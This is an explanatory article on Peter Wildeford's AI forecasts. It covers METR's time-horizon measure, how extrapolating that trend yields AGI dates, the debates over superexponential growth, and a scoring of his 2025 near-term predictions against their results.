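# Peter Wildeford's forecasts of AI capabilities and timelines

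## Wildeford's forecasting record and the measure the forecasts rest on

Peter Wildeford is a competitive forecaster and AI policy researcher in Washington, D.C. He publishes predictions about AI in The Power Law, a newsletter he started in early 2025. Some predictions cover the next few months, such as how well a new model will do on a test of software work. Others give a date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches humans at nearly all cognitive work. Many of his numbers rest on the time horizon, a measure that the evaluation nonprofit METR introduced in March 2025. An AI's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled human.

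### Career and contest record

Wildeford spent five years as a data scientist at DataRobot, Avant and other companies, according to the podcast Clearer Thinking. He co-founded Rethink Priorities, a research organisation in the effective altruism movement, and ran it as co-CEO. He then co-founded the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. He still gave IAPS as his workplace on the social network Bluesky in November 2025, but he is now Head of Policy at the AI Policy Network, according to his mentor profile at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. The network campaigns for policies to prepare the United States for superintelligence, so he now makes forecasts while holding a job that presumes very capable AI is coming.

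When he launched the newsletter, Wildeford promised "forecast-driven analysis" of AI, national security and emerging technology. Not all of the newsletter is his own work. Reletter's directory entry, *The Power Law*, also credits Oscar Delaney and Erich Grunewald.

Wildeford had an early success in 2021, when the container ship Ever Given blocked the Suez Canal. He predicted when the canal would clear more accurately than most, and made a triple-digit percentage return betting on it at Polymarket, according to the podcast The Right Side of Maybe. At the time he ranked in the top 100 on Metaculus, a site that collects and scores users' probabilities. Later profiles listed him in the top 50 and then the top 20.

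Wildeford's biggest win came in the 2025 edition of the yearly forecasting contest that the blog Astral Codex Ten holds with Metaculus. He placed first among 2,975 participants, according to the blog's *Open Thread 419*, and the best bot came ninth. The winner of a contest that large almost certainly had luck as well as skill, because a few bold answers that turn out right can separate first place from fiftieth. According to the same announcement, he "regularly makes the top 20 or so", which is probably better evidence of skill, since luck seldom repeats year after year.

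Wildeford is a "superforecaster" only in the loose sense. Strictly, the term refers to people whom the Good Judgment Project picked from the top 2% of participants in a tournament funded by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, or whom the project's successor company has since recognised. Wildeford's published credentials are Metaculus rankings and contest places. He describes himself on the Effective Altruism Forum as a professional forecaster who specialises in geopolitics and elections.

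Forecasters state their views as probabilities. A median date is the date by which a forecaster thinks an event has a 50% chance of having happened. A 90% interval is a range that the forecaster thinks has a 90% chance of containing the true value. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. About 70% of the events that a well-calibrated forecaster calls 70% likely will happen.

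One-year contests test calibration fairly directly because their questions resolve. A date for AGI is a single question that may stay open for a decade, and errors that hardly show over one year build up over ten. Suppose an ability doubles every seven months, but a forecaster believes it doubles every five. After a year, the forecaster expects 5.3-fold growth and the actual growth is 3.3-fold, a gap that a noisy measurement can hide. But seventeen doublings take about ten years, and the forecaster expects them in about seven. Wildeford's record is a good reason to take his near-term numbers and stated uncertainty seriously, but it is much weaker evidence for a date in the 2030s, and weaker still because his speciality is politics, not technology.

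### Betting on no change, or extending the line

In September 2025 Polymarket (2025) published an interview with Wildeford in its newsletter, The Oracle, under the headline "Nothing Ever Happens". Wildeford (2025) reposted it a day later in *The Power Law*. The headline is a half-serious rule that bettors should go against the dramatic outcome, because people overrate the chance of exciting events and most startling predictions fail. The rule is about base rates, or how often events of a given kind happen. A forecaster who wants to know whether a government will fall this year would first count how often such governments fall in a year, and then turn to the news.

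Wildeford's other main habit is to draw on other people's knowledge. When Israel attacked Iran, he consulted three people with good track records on the Middle East and looked for what their views had in common. "I add very little of my own value," he said of his forecasting. He also considers knowing when not to forecast a question part of the skill.

Polymarket's own figures partly support the betting rule. Across all its resolved markets, 73.3% ended in "No", according to Protos' *This bot only bets 'No' on Polymarket*. Yet the bot in the title, which the artist Sterling Crispin built to bet "No" every time, lost money. Betting on the base rate isn't profitable once the price reflects it. If a "No" share costs 80 cents and pays a dollar 73% of the time, the buyer loses about seven cents on average. So the rule helps only where other people have overpriced dramatic outcomes, and Wildeford's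 results must come partly from picking those cases.

A more serious objection is that past cases do not cover every event. Zucker's *Against "Nothing Ever Happens"* uses Covid as an example. In January 2020, Vox said that the virus would not become a deadly pandemic, and Anthony Fauci said that it was not a major threat to Americans. Both statements were consistent with the base rate for new viruses. A rule of following base rates can be right for years and then fail on the question that matters most, and a contest that weights all questions equally would barely penalize that failure.

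A month before the interview, Wildeford had described forecasting differently. In *GPT-5*, a post on OpenAI's release of that model, he called it "a matter of looking at past trendlines and then continuing them out". The two rules give the same forecast for most political questions, since the trend is flat, but they can give different ones for AI. If "nothing ever happens" means that things stay as they are, next year's systems will do about what this year's do. But if the time horizon keeps doubling every seven months or so, as METR first estimated, next year's systems will handle tasks about three times as long, and systems the year after that will handle tasks about eleven times as long.

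One way to reconcile the rules is to treat the trend as the status quo, so that a sudden leap and a sudden stall both count as dramatic changes. Wildeford reasons roughly like this in the GPT-5 post, where caution and the trend supported the same forecast. GPT-5 was on trend, so he left his median date for AGI at 2033. He also thought it less likely than before that reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) would bring extremely fast progress, an idea that had gained ground after OpenAI demonstrated its o3 model in December 2024.

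Base rates and trend extrapolation lead to different forecasts for AGI. No such system existed when Wildeford wrote, so a count of past cases gives no support for expecting one, while a rising trend line reaches any level if extended far enough. Wildeford relies on the trend here, and his median forecast for AGI is 2033.

Extrapolating the trend can also underestimate progress. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes a forecast from January 2026, when the best measured model had a time horizon of about five hours at 50% success. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra, who now works at METR, allowed for some acceleration and chose a median of 24 hours. By early March, METR had estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. That increase amounted to more than half of the doublings Cotra had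 expected for the whole year, although the estimate's 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with a collection of tasks, nearly all of them computer work. David Rein, a co-author of the original paper, described some of them in a podcast interview, AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). An easy task is to look at a few file names and pick the one likely to hold a password, which takes a person seconds. A longer one is to write 20 or 30 lines of code that process a small data file, which takes an experienced data scientist a few minutes. One of the longest is to repair a neural network's embeddings (the lists of numbers that stand for words inside it) after someone has scrambled them. Machine-learning engineers take about eight hours to do decently well on tasks of this class.

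METR then times people with reasonable expertise in the field on the tasks. It counts only the successful attempts and takes the geometric mean of their times, which reduces the effect of one very slow worker. For times of one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. For some tasks, especially long ones, METR has no timed attempt and estimates the length.

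Daniel Filan, the interviewer, saw a problem with counting only successes. Someone who can solve a simple differential equation may do it as quickly as another person multiplies 67 by 34 by hand, yet the equation is plainly harder in some sense. Rein replied that METR wants to leave expertise out. Models could already solve Olympiad mathematics problems but still failed at errands slightly harder than booking a flight. He suggested that task length may track something like the number of actions a task requires, though he called this an open area of research.

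The AI then attempts the same tasks, and METR records how often it succeeds. Success rates fall as tasks get longer, and METR fits a logistic curve to the decline. This is an S-shaped curve that runs from near 100% down to near zero, with task length on a logarithmic scale. One way to write it is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the chance of success, t the length of the task for a human, h the 50% time horizon and b the steepness of the fall. When t equals h, the fraction t/h is 1 and p is one half. The success rate at which one reads off the curve is the reliability level, usually 50% or 80%.

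The following success rates are invented, to show the procedure on a small scale.

| Human time for the task | Success rate of the AI (invented) | Fitted curve, with h = 60 minutes and b = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 95% | 94% |
| 15 minutes | 78% | 80% |
| 1 hour | 52% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 19% | 20% |
| 16 hours | 5% | 6% |

This imaginary model has a time horizon of one hour at 50% reliability and 15 minutes at 80%. If its success rate fell more steeply with task length, say with b = 2, the 50% horizon would still be one hour, but the 80% horizon would rise to 30 minutes. A time horizon therefore means little unless its reliability level is also given.

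The gap is wide for real models. GPT-5 had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% but only 25 minutes at 80%, as tdo (2025) pointed out in *tdko's Shortform* on LessWrong. These figures imply a b of about 0.8 in the formula above, which would put the 90% time horizon near nine minutes. The nine-minute figure would give an employer who needs work done right nine times in ten a very different impression of GPT-5 than the two-hour one.

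The time horizon estimates also depend on the choice of curve. A few failures on very easy tasks are enough to flatten the whole fit, which raises the 50% time horizon and lowers the 80% one. In a March 2026 note, METR (2026) estimated that other reasonable curves would cut recent models' 50% time horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. The limited set of tasks adds more uncertainty. About 230 tasks cover everything from one second to more than 20 hours, and none is longer than 30 hours. The resulting intervals often span a factor of two in both directions.

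The method also needs tasks that a model fails, because the upper end of the curve can't be estimated without them. The newsletter Understanding AI explained that Claude Opus 4.6's interval was so wide because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection. METR had already tried to include more long tasks in January 2026, when it enlarged the collection from 170 tasks to 228 and the number that take eight hours or longer from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). The older figures remain available as version 1.0 on METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and Wildeford's mid-2025 forecasts correspond to that version.

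The hours in a time horizon measure human labour, as one of the paper's main authors stressed in a January note from METR (2026). An AI with a time horizon of two hours may need far less time, or more, for a job that takes a person two hours, though readers often take the figure to mean that the AI can work alone for that long.

The hours are based mostly on software tasks and don't represent work in general. Rein said METR focuses on software because the dangers it worries about most involve programming, cybersecurity and AI research, because developers put most of their effort into those areas, and because a computer can check the answers. He granted that this focus may overstate what AI can do in other fields. Wildeford made much the same point in the GPT-5 post, where he wrote that benchmarks favour well-specified tasks with checkable answers, the tasks on which reinforcement learning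 improves models most.

METR's November 2026 update partly addressed the complaint. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) extended the evaluations in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The new tasks include much longer and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). One task asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and judged none of them useful.

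## From METR's trend to a date for AGI

METR published its trend in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of the best models, had a 50% time horizon of around 50 minutes, and the longest time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR added that growth might have sped up in 2024. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a later LessWrong post about METR's 2026 figures, the faster rate was a doubling every three to five months, but METR had only six data points for it. The 2026 figures support the faster rate.

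That spring, Wildeford responded in The Power Law with "Forecaster reacts: METR's bombshell paper about AI acceleration". He used the trend as a starting point for estimating when AGI will arrive, and warned that AI's skill at software probably makes it look closer to AGI than it is.

### How the model produces a date

The code for a model of this kind comes from a GitHub account named peterhurford, which appears to be Wildeford's. Another user, whymath, keeps a copy. Its notes, titled *METR Timelines Model*, list three uncertain inputs: what AI can do now, what AGI would have to do, and how fast AI is progressing. The model uses Monte Carlo simulation. It draws a value for each input from a range, calculates when the trend would reach AGI, and repeats this many times to produce a spread of dates.

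*AGI Timelines Model (METR)*, a later version by whymath, cites Wildeford's post in its notes, which describe an app that runs 100,000 draws. Users set the starting task length, the task length that counts as AGI and the doubling time, and can make the growth accelerate. An advanced mode adds the reliability level, a boost for getting more out of a model, and an adjustment for task complexity. Any correction for non-software work is most likely in the task complexity adjustment. Whymath may have added some of these settings.

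Neither set of notes includes the values Wildeford chose or the dates he got from them. In the GPT-5 post, he left his median at 2033 but didn't say how much that date depended on the METR trend.

One reader of the GPT-5 post argued that the median should have moved slightly later. In forecasts of this kind, a few slow runs end decades away and pull the average date later than the median. The reader thought evidence that AI is on trend should narrow the spread without changing the average, which would move the median closer to the average, though probably not by much.

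### The arithmetic

The core of the calculation fits on one line:

date = start + D × log₂(L / H)

H is the starting time horizon, L is the task length the forecaster equates with AGI, and D is the doubling time. The logarithm gives the number of doublings between H and L.

If AI's time horizon was one hour in March 2025, reaching a work month, which METR counts as 167 hours, would take about 7.4 doublings. AI would reach that goal in mid-2029 if each doubling took seven months, or in August 2027 if each took four. The LessWrong post *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane* quotes METR's own range for the same goal as late 2028 to early 2031.

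These dates are for 50% reliability. METR found that 80% time horizons were about five times shorter and grew at a similar rate. Closing a fivefold gap takes another 2.3 doublings, which adds 16 months at the slower rate and nine at the faster. The table illustrates the method with several goals and is not Wildeford's own forecast.

| Goal | Doublings from one hour | Date at seven months each | Date at four months each |
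|---|---|---|---|
| Work month at 50% | 7.4 | mid-2029 | August 2027 |
| Work month at 80% | 9.7 | late 2030 | mid-2028 |
| Work year at 80% | 13.3 | late 2032 | August 2029 |
| Work month at 98% | 13.9 | spring 2033 | late 2029 |

The last row is included because some jobs are worth automating only at 98% reliability or more, as one of the METR paper's main authors wrote in METR's January 2026 note. The row extends the fitted curve well past the point where anyone has measured it. According to the note, measuring a 99% time horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, almost none of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% time horizon would be measured as zero. METR does expect time horizons at higher reliability levels to grow at a similar rate.

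Two of the slower dates are close to Wildeford's 2033. Many other combinations of inputs would also give a date near 2033, so the match is not evidence of which inputs he used.

The choice of goal matters as much as the doubling time, and forecasters who agree on much else can choose very different goals. For the scenario AI 2027, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic both estimated when AI would become a superhuman coder. Lifland required an 80% time horizon of ten years and Jurkovic required one of six weeks, according to the blogger titotal's *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* (2025). Those goals are 6.3 doublings apart, which is nearly four years if each doubling takes seven months.

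The starting point matters much less than the doubling time. If METR had overstated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon by a factor of two, every date in the table would be one doubling time later. An error of one month in the doubling time would move the date in the first row by about as much, and the date in the last row by almost twice as much.

### Tasks that a computer can check

Wildeford's main reservation was about treating progress in software as a measure of progress in everything else. A Hacker News discussion of the post, *Forecaster reacts* (2025), quotes his guess that "software engineering skills overestimate total progress on AGI". His reason was that automated tests can verify code, so a model in training can write a program, learn within seconds whether it works, and try again many thousands of times. Most real-world work is messier and gives little feedback. For example, automated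 tests can't judge a negotiation, and a business plan may take years to fail.

In the GPT-5 post, Wildeford applied the argument to benchmarks in general. He also couldn't rule out that models had memorised some of the answers. He most wanted to know whether reinforcement learning on checkable problems would carry over to writing, research and analysis. His own experience was discouraging, since GPT-5's writing got worse when the model thought for longer. AI agents that book flights and hotels had also made less progress than he had hoped.

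METR's measurements support his view of the size of the gap. Time horizons in mathematics were close to those in software, but those for visual computer use (operating a screen as a person does) were 40 to 100 times shorter, according to the January note. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's time horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. The research organisation Epoch AI used such differences to explain why so many jobs that take people well under an hour had not been automated when AI could supposedly do hour-long tasks.

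If visual computer use improves at the same rate as software but starts 40 times lower, it is 5.3 doublings behind. At seven months per doubling, it would reach tasks that take a person one month of work about three years after software does, in August 2032. If AGI must be able to use a screen, or also do physical tasks such as making coffee, it would therefore arrive well after the date for software alone.

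A forecast of long time horizons does not have to come with an early date for AGI. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, the author expected time horizons of years to decades on easily checked software tasks by the end of 2026, but put the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 at a little under 30%.

The usual reply, as the Hacker News user nojs argued, is that forecasters give software so much weight because coding skill speeds up AI research, which then speeds up everything else. On this view, an AI that is bad at reading a child's drawing (apparently one of Wildeford's examples) could still help build one that is good at it.

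Two other users objected. One compared research to a maze, where going faster down the wrong path doesn't help. The other guessed that 100,000 more engineers wouldn't make OpenAI's models much better, because computing power for experiments is scarcer than programmers. The second objection seems stronger to me, since a lab with unlimited programmers would still have to wait for its training runs.

 

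In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a small pilot study, experts gave a 20% chance that AI progress would become three times as fast by 2029, and superforecasters gave 8%. Both groups therefore considered the feedback loop a serious possibility, but an unlikely one.

Wildeford and nojs can both be right because their points concern different inputs. Wildeford's reservation puts the goal further away, while nojs's reply shortens the doubling time. In the example above, the two effects roughly cancel. With a fortyfold lag and a doubling every four months, visual computer use reaches the work month in mid-2029, the same date as software alone with a doubling every seven months.

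### Criticisms of the trend

*Against the METR graph*, published by the newsletter Transformer, is the harshest attack on METR's measure. It argues that the benchmark "tells us almost nothing" about whether AI will transform the economy, partly because METR tests models on contrived and unrealistic software tasks. METR concedes much of this. Its tasks are mostly self-contained and well defined, and a model needs no prior knowledge of a codebase to do them. METR later found that models performed substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scoring.

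METR's best defence is that the forecast depends on the slope. If unrealistic tasks make every model look four times better than it is, dates slip by two doubling times, but the growth rate stays the same. This defence fails if the exaggeration grows over time, which it might. AI companies can train on anything that a computer can grade, and as they do more of this, scores could rise faster than usefulness. To avoid overstating real-world ability, METR would have to build more realistic gradable tasks than the companies do, which, according to the January note, is hard.

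Another weakness is the small number of tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 of METR's original tasks were between one and four hours long, the range of the best models' time horizons through 2025. METR's Tom Cunningham has also noted that the lengths of most of the longer tasks are only estimates. If those estimates are consistently too high or too low, METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025. This uncertainty is a serious problem for choosing between the two date columns in the table.

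The January note still forecasts a long-run doubling time of six to seven months and a work-month time horizon in 2030. But it also reports that time horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after the paper, or one doubling about every three and a half months. If that pace lasted, they would reach a work-month well before 2030.

It is also unclear what the longest time horizons would mean. One Hacker News user joked that by 2035 AI would do tasks that take humans millennia. If the time horizon doubles every seven months, it would be about 57 working years at the start of 2035, and if it doubles every four months, about 350,000. No person has ever done a task of either length alone. Even month-long projects involve colleagues and managers, but none of METR's tasks has the AI work with a person. METR's data therefore can't show whether an AI with a three-year time horizon could do a three-year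 job unsupervised or would need a manager's regular feedback.

The trend is therefore weak evidence for a particular year, but it still has some value. The LessWrong post that quoted METR's range argued in 2025 that people were reading far too much into the paper, but its author added "It looks like I was wrong!" in 2026.

### Superexponential growth

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027, thinks a straight extrapolation gives dates that are too late. He expects superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. He argues that it would be strange for an AI that reliably completes tasks that take a professional ten years to need another two years of progress before it could manage tasks of 160 years. An AI that can handle ten-year tasks probably already has most of the skills a person needs for much longer ones. An AI that matched humans at everything would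 have no upper limit on task length, so the curve must bend upwards at some point.

Kokotajlo suggested that each doubling might take 10% less time than the last. If the first takes D months and each one is shorter by a fraction a, then n doublings take

D × (1 − (1 − a)ⁿ) / a

months. However large n becomes, the total never exceeds D / a. Starting from one hour in March 2025 with D at seven months and a at 10%, AI reaches the work month in spring 2028, about a year earlier than on the straight line. The time horizon becomes infinite after 70 months, in January 2031.

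If each doubling is only 5% shorter than the last, the work month moves to late 2028, a delay of about half a year, but the infinite time horizon moves by almost six years, to late 2036. A few years of noisy data can't reveal such a small difference in the doublings. The January note has a similar example from the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027. In its model, changing how quickly the doublings get easier moves the arrival of the first fully automated coder anywhere between 2028 and 2050.

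titotal's main complaint is about this formula. Because the limit is D / a, the starting time horizon drops out, and the curve reaches infinity on the same date even if AI begins with a time horizon of nanoseconds. titotal also doubts that long tasks get easier for AI, since it has far fewer examples of year-long projects to learn from than of hour-long ones. To show how little the data settle, he drew six curves that arguably fit them. They put superhuman coders anywhere from less than a year away to never.

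Lifland, replying for himself and Kokotajlo, granted that their choice of curve was "fairly arbitrary". He had given superexponential growth a 45% chance in the original model, and argued that a forecaster should estimate an important factor even without good data on it. He said the case for superexponential growth is much stronger for long tasks. Going from 100 years to 1,000 seemed easier to him than going from one day to ten, but he was less sure about going from one week to ten. In the group's next model, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the median date for fully automated coding was about three to five years later than before.

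*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits several shapes to METR's results, including steady growth, accelerating growth and an S-curve that levels off, and finds little evidence for any one shape over the others. More statistical analysis of the same data would not resolve the dispute, so forecasters have to rely on their prior beliefs about which shape is likely.

Kokotajlo's argument is convincing once an AI can do a decade's work, but it is much weaker for tasks of hours or days, the range METR had data for in 2025. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) similarly predicts that superexponential growth will eventually matter a great deal, but won't shorten doubling times much until AI can do month-long tasks at 80% reliability. If so, the first two rows of the table need little correction, and superexponential growth mainly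 shortens the wait between month-long software tasks and AGI.

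## Short-run predictions checked against results

In 2025, Wildeford made predictions about the following few months. Four now have outcomes, and he withdrew a fifth. His AGI forecast for 2033 has no result yet.

| Made in | Subject | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-5's 50% time horizon | 2h54m (90% interval 1.4 to 4.4 hours) | 2h17m, inside the interval |
| October 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5's 50% time horizon | 2 to 4 hours | 1h53m, just below the range |
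| August 2025 | Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 | $32 billion | about $30.5 billion |
| 2025 | Gigawatt data centres before mid-2026 | "very likely" | depends on which power figure counts |
| September 2025 | A 10-gigawatt OpenAI cluster | around 2027–2028 | withdrawn |

### GPT-5

Wildeford lists his GPT-5 forecast next to METR's result in a footnote to his post on the model. His central estimate was 1.27 times METR's result, a difference of about a third of a doubling. If time horizons double every seven months, that is a little under two and a half months of progress.

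Wildeford's interval was much wider than his error. It spanned about 1.65 doublings, or nearly a year of progress at the seven-month rate. Its lower bound was 84 minutes, below the 92 minutes METR had estimated for OpenAI's o3 in April, so the forecast would have counted as correct even if GPT-5 had done slightly worse than o3.

Wildeford's predicted range was wide enough that GPT-5's result fits several rates of growth. Over the just under four months between o3 and GPT-5, his central estimate implies a doubling about every four months, while METR's measurement implies one about every six and a half. But if the comparison starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50 minutes in February, the same measurement implies a doubling every 3.7 months. GPT-5 therefore supports either METR's slower rate or its faster one, depending on the starting model.

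By a rough calculation, GPT-5's on-trend result barely narrows the spread of AGI dates, although the reader who commented on the post expected such a result to narrow it. If a forecaster gives equal odds to doubling times of seven months and four months, and treats the width of Wildeford's interval as the noise in a single measurement, then starting from o3, the seven-month doubling time implies 133 minutes for GPT-5 and the four-month one implies 175. METR's measurement of 137 minutes would raise the probability of the seven-month doubling time only from 50% to about 56%, and the two doubling times lead to AGI dates that are years apart.

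GPT-5 was much better evidence against extremely fast growth. With a doubling every two months, it would have reached about five and a half hours. On the same assumptions, the measurement favours the seven-month rate over the two-month rate by roughly 25 to 1. Wildeford therefore had good reason to count GPT-5 as evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning would make progress explode in 2025.

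METR's own range for GPT-5, 1 to 4.5 hours, was wider than Wildeford's interval. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest. Replacing a few tasks could therefore shift the estimate noticeably. The error is somewhat smaller when METR compares models with each other, because the models tend to do well or badly together. Wildeford was predicting METR's next number from its earlier ones, so some of the error cancels, and a forecast of METR's estimate can be more precise than METR's measurement of the ability behind it.

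Other forecasters had similar expectations. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted a time horizon 15 minutes short of twice o3's, or 2 hours 49 minutes, five minutes from Wildeford's figure. Both forecasts were probably based more on the trend than on anything either forecaster knew about GPT-5.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5

METR's result for Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell outside Wildeford's range by only seven minutes. He made the forecast in October, probably before the result was public. METR's update log lists the model under 30 September, but METR announced the figure later. Anthropic had released the model only on 29 September, and METR says that an evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks.

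The seven-minute miss is very small compared with METR's measurement error. Wildeford's range of two to four hours for Claude Sonnet 4.5 spanned one doubling, which made it proportionally narrower than his range for GPT-5. If he had kept the same midpoint on a logarithmic scale and used the GPT-5 width, the range would have run from about 1.6 to 5 hours and included the result. How serious the miss is also depends on the probability he attached to the range, since a 50% interval should miss half the time.

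The most likely reason for the overshoot is that METR's trend follows the longest time horizon of any model, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 didn't set a record. Its time horizon was shorter than that of GPT-5, which was almost two months older. Applying the record-setters' trend to a mid-sized model will usually produce too high a forecast. Anthropic was still making normal progress. Claude Sonnet 4 had a time horizon of 68 minutes in May, and Sonnet 4.5 improved on that at a rate of about one doubling every six months.

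METR's estimate for Anthropic's larger model soon fell on the other side of the range. The LessWrong post *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49* reports the estimate for the model, which Anthropic released in late November, eight weeks after Claude Sonnet 4.5. Extending Wildeford's central estimate for GPT-5 to its release date gives about 4.1 hours with a seven-month doubling time and 5.4 hours with a four-month one. METR's figure falls between the two, so the trend behind the GPT-5 forecast was still holding up well at the end of the year.

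That measurement was noisy too. One commenter on the post pointed out that Claude Opus 4.5 had succeeded on a quarter of the tasks between two and four hours long, but on about half of those between four and 16 hours. This is probably because each group had so few tasks.

### Revenue

The revenue forecast is the most accurate of the set. In the GPT-5 post, Wildeford expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $32 billion at the end of 2025. He defined this as their December revenue multiplied by 12, following a Metaculus question, and left out Google DeepMind and Meta for lack of reliable figures. Sage, a forecasting group that had asked about the same three companies in a survey, using the same formula, later put the figure at about $30.5 billion.

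Wildeford's forecast was about 5% too high, equal to some ten days of growth at the rate revenue was rising. The figure was also hard to predict in August. *AI is probably not a bubble*, Wildeford's post from that October, puts revenue at OpenAI, the largest of the three companies, at $13 billion in August.

The forecast did benefit from being made late in the year. At the beginning of 2025, projections for the three companies totaled about $17 billion, little more than half the eventual figure. By August, Wildeford could extend a trend that had already exceeded expectations, and he had less than five months left to predict.

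The result is approximate because these were private companies, and estimates of their revenue came partly from press reports. Sage's figure for December 2024 was around $4.5 billion, but another estimate put it at $6.4 billion. If the December 2025 figure is similarly uncertain, the 5% error shows little more than that Wildeford was close. He also gave no interval in the post, so the forecast tests his accuracy but not his calibration.

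### Data centres

*2025 in AI predictions*, a LessWrong collection of forecasts, quotes Wildeford as writing that no data centre yet ran at a gigawatt or more, but that it was "very likely we will see fully operational 1GW data centers before mid-2026". A gigawatt is somewhat more than San Diego's average electricity use.

The outcome depends on how power is defined. Measured by IT power, the capacity available to the computing hardware alone, no site had reached a gigawatt by the middle of 2026. Epoch AI put Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses, at 910 megawatts in March and xAI's Colossus 2 at 946 in mid-June. New Carlisle passed a gigawatt in the autumn, and Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists it at about 1,037 megawatts in November.

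Total facility power also includes cooling and other overheads. Epoch AI estimates it by multiplying IT power by about 1.2 for companies such as Amazon and Google and by 1.4 for most others. That gives New Carlisle nearly 1.1 gigawatts in March and Colossus 2 about 1.3 in June, so Wildeford's forecast would have come true months before its deadline. A "1GW data center" more naturally refers to a site's electricity demand, so on balance the forecast should count as correct. The phrase "fully operational" complicates this because both sites are still growing, and New Carlisle should eventually reach 1,925 megawatts of IT power.

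The choice of definition greatly affects the score. Forecasters often use the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If "very likely" means 90%, the penalty is 0.01 if Wildeford was right and 0.81 if he was wrong. Better measurement might not settle whether he was right. Epoch AI expects only about 80% of its IT power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, so Colossus 2 may well have had a gigawatt of IT power in June.

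A second forecast about data centres went worse. In September 2025, Nvidia announced that it would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as the company deployed at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. In a Twitter thread reproduced in the LessWrong post *OpenAI Shows Us The Money*, Wildeford wrote that he expected "the 10GW OpenAI cluster" to become operational around 2027–2028. A commenter objected that no such cluster was planned. The commenter said that the 10 gigawatts were a total for all of OpenAI's data centres, that Nvidia would invest as each gigawatt was deployed, and that much of the capacity would serve users. The commenter expected the largest training systems of 2027–2028 to use about two gigawatts.

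Wildeford withdrew the prediction in the comments, saying that he had spoken "too quickly" and that it was based on a confusion. He was right to withdraw it, because the largest site that Epoch AI tracks for 2028, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should have about 2.3 gigawatts of IT power. The record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Even at that pace, no site will reach 10 gigawatts until about mid-2029.

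Wildeford misread what the announcement meant, and he could not have caught the mistake by checking a trend line. He made it in a thread responding to the news, while the GPT-5 forecast came from a model and had a stated interval, so it would be unfair to treat the two as equally considered. But many readers see his forecasts on social media, where it is hard to tell the quick ones from the careful ones.

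### Forecasts still open

In the October 2025 post on whether AI is a bubble, Wildeford gave a roughly 30% chance of a significant AI-driven market correction within three years, with AI-heavy stocks falling by more than 20%. He gave about 55% to a milder outcome, in which OpenAI renegotiates some of its commitments and raises money on worse terms, but AI keeps improving and the market doesn't crash. That leaves around 15% for everything else, including a boom with no setbacks.

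The window runs until October 2028. If the risk is constant, a 30% chance over three years is about 11% a year, so a first year without a 20% fall would be only weak evidence for his forecast. The forecast could also be hard to score because Wildeford didn't list the AI-heavy stocks, and a single company's shares fall by 20% far more often than a broad index does. Someone would also have to decide whether AI had caused the fall, and fair judges might disagree, since a sharp rise in interest rates could bring down the same stocks.

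### Accuracy, width and selection

Wildeford's near-term numbers were close to the actual results. For comparison, *2025 in AI predictions* judged 12 earlier predictions by various people, most of them about 2025. Ten were false or mostly false, one was partly correct, and one was correct. The correct one came from the AI critic Gary Marcus, who predicted that no system would manage more than four of a list of hard tasks. Most of the wrong predictions overestimated AI. *2025 in AI predictions* warns of a selection effect, since people who make striking predictions about the near future are more likely to expect impressive progress.

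Wildeford's errors are in the same direction but far smaller. Both time horizons were below his central values, revenue was slightly lower than he predicted, and his forecast for the 10-gigawatt cluster was much too early. Three or four errors in one direction could easily be chance, and the two time-horizon forecasts aren't independent because they are based on the same trend.

There is less evidence on whether his intervals are the right width. GPT-5 is the only case here with both a stated 90% interval and a result. The result fell inside the interval, but a forecaster whose 90% intervals were right only half the time would have had an even chance of the same success. Telling 90% coverage from 70% takes about 20 forecasts, with 18 expected hits at 90% and 14 at 70%, and even then luck would make the difference uncertain.

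Short lead times also helped Wildeford's forecasts. All the scored ones were for less than a year ahead, which left less time for the rate of growth to change. Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026 used the same measure and a similar method, but looked too low within two months.

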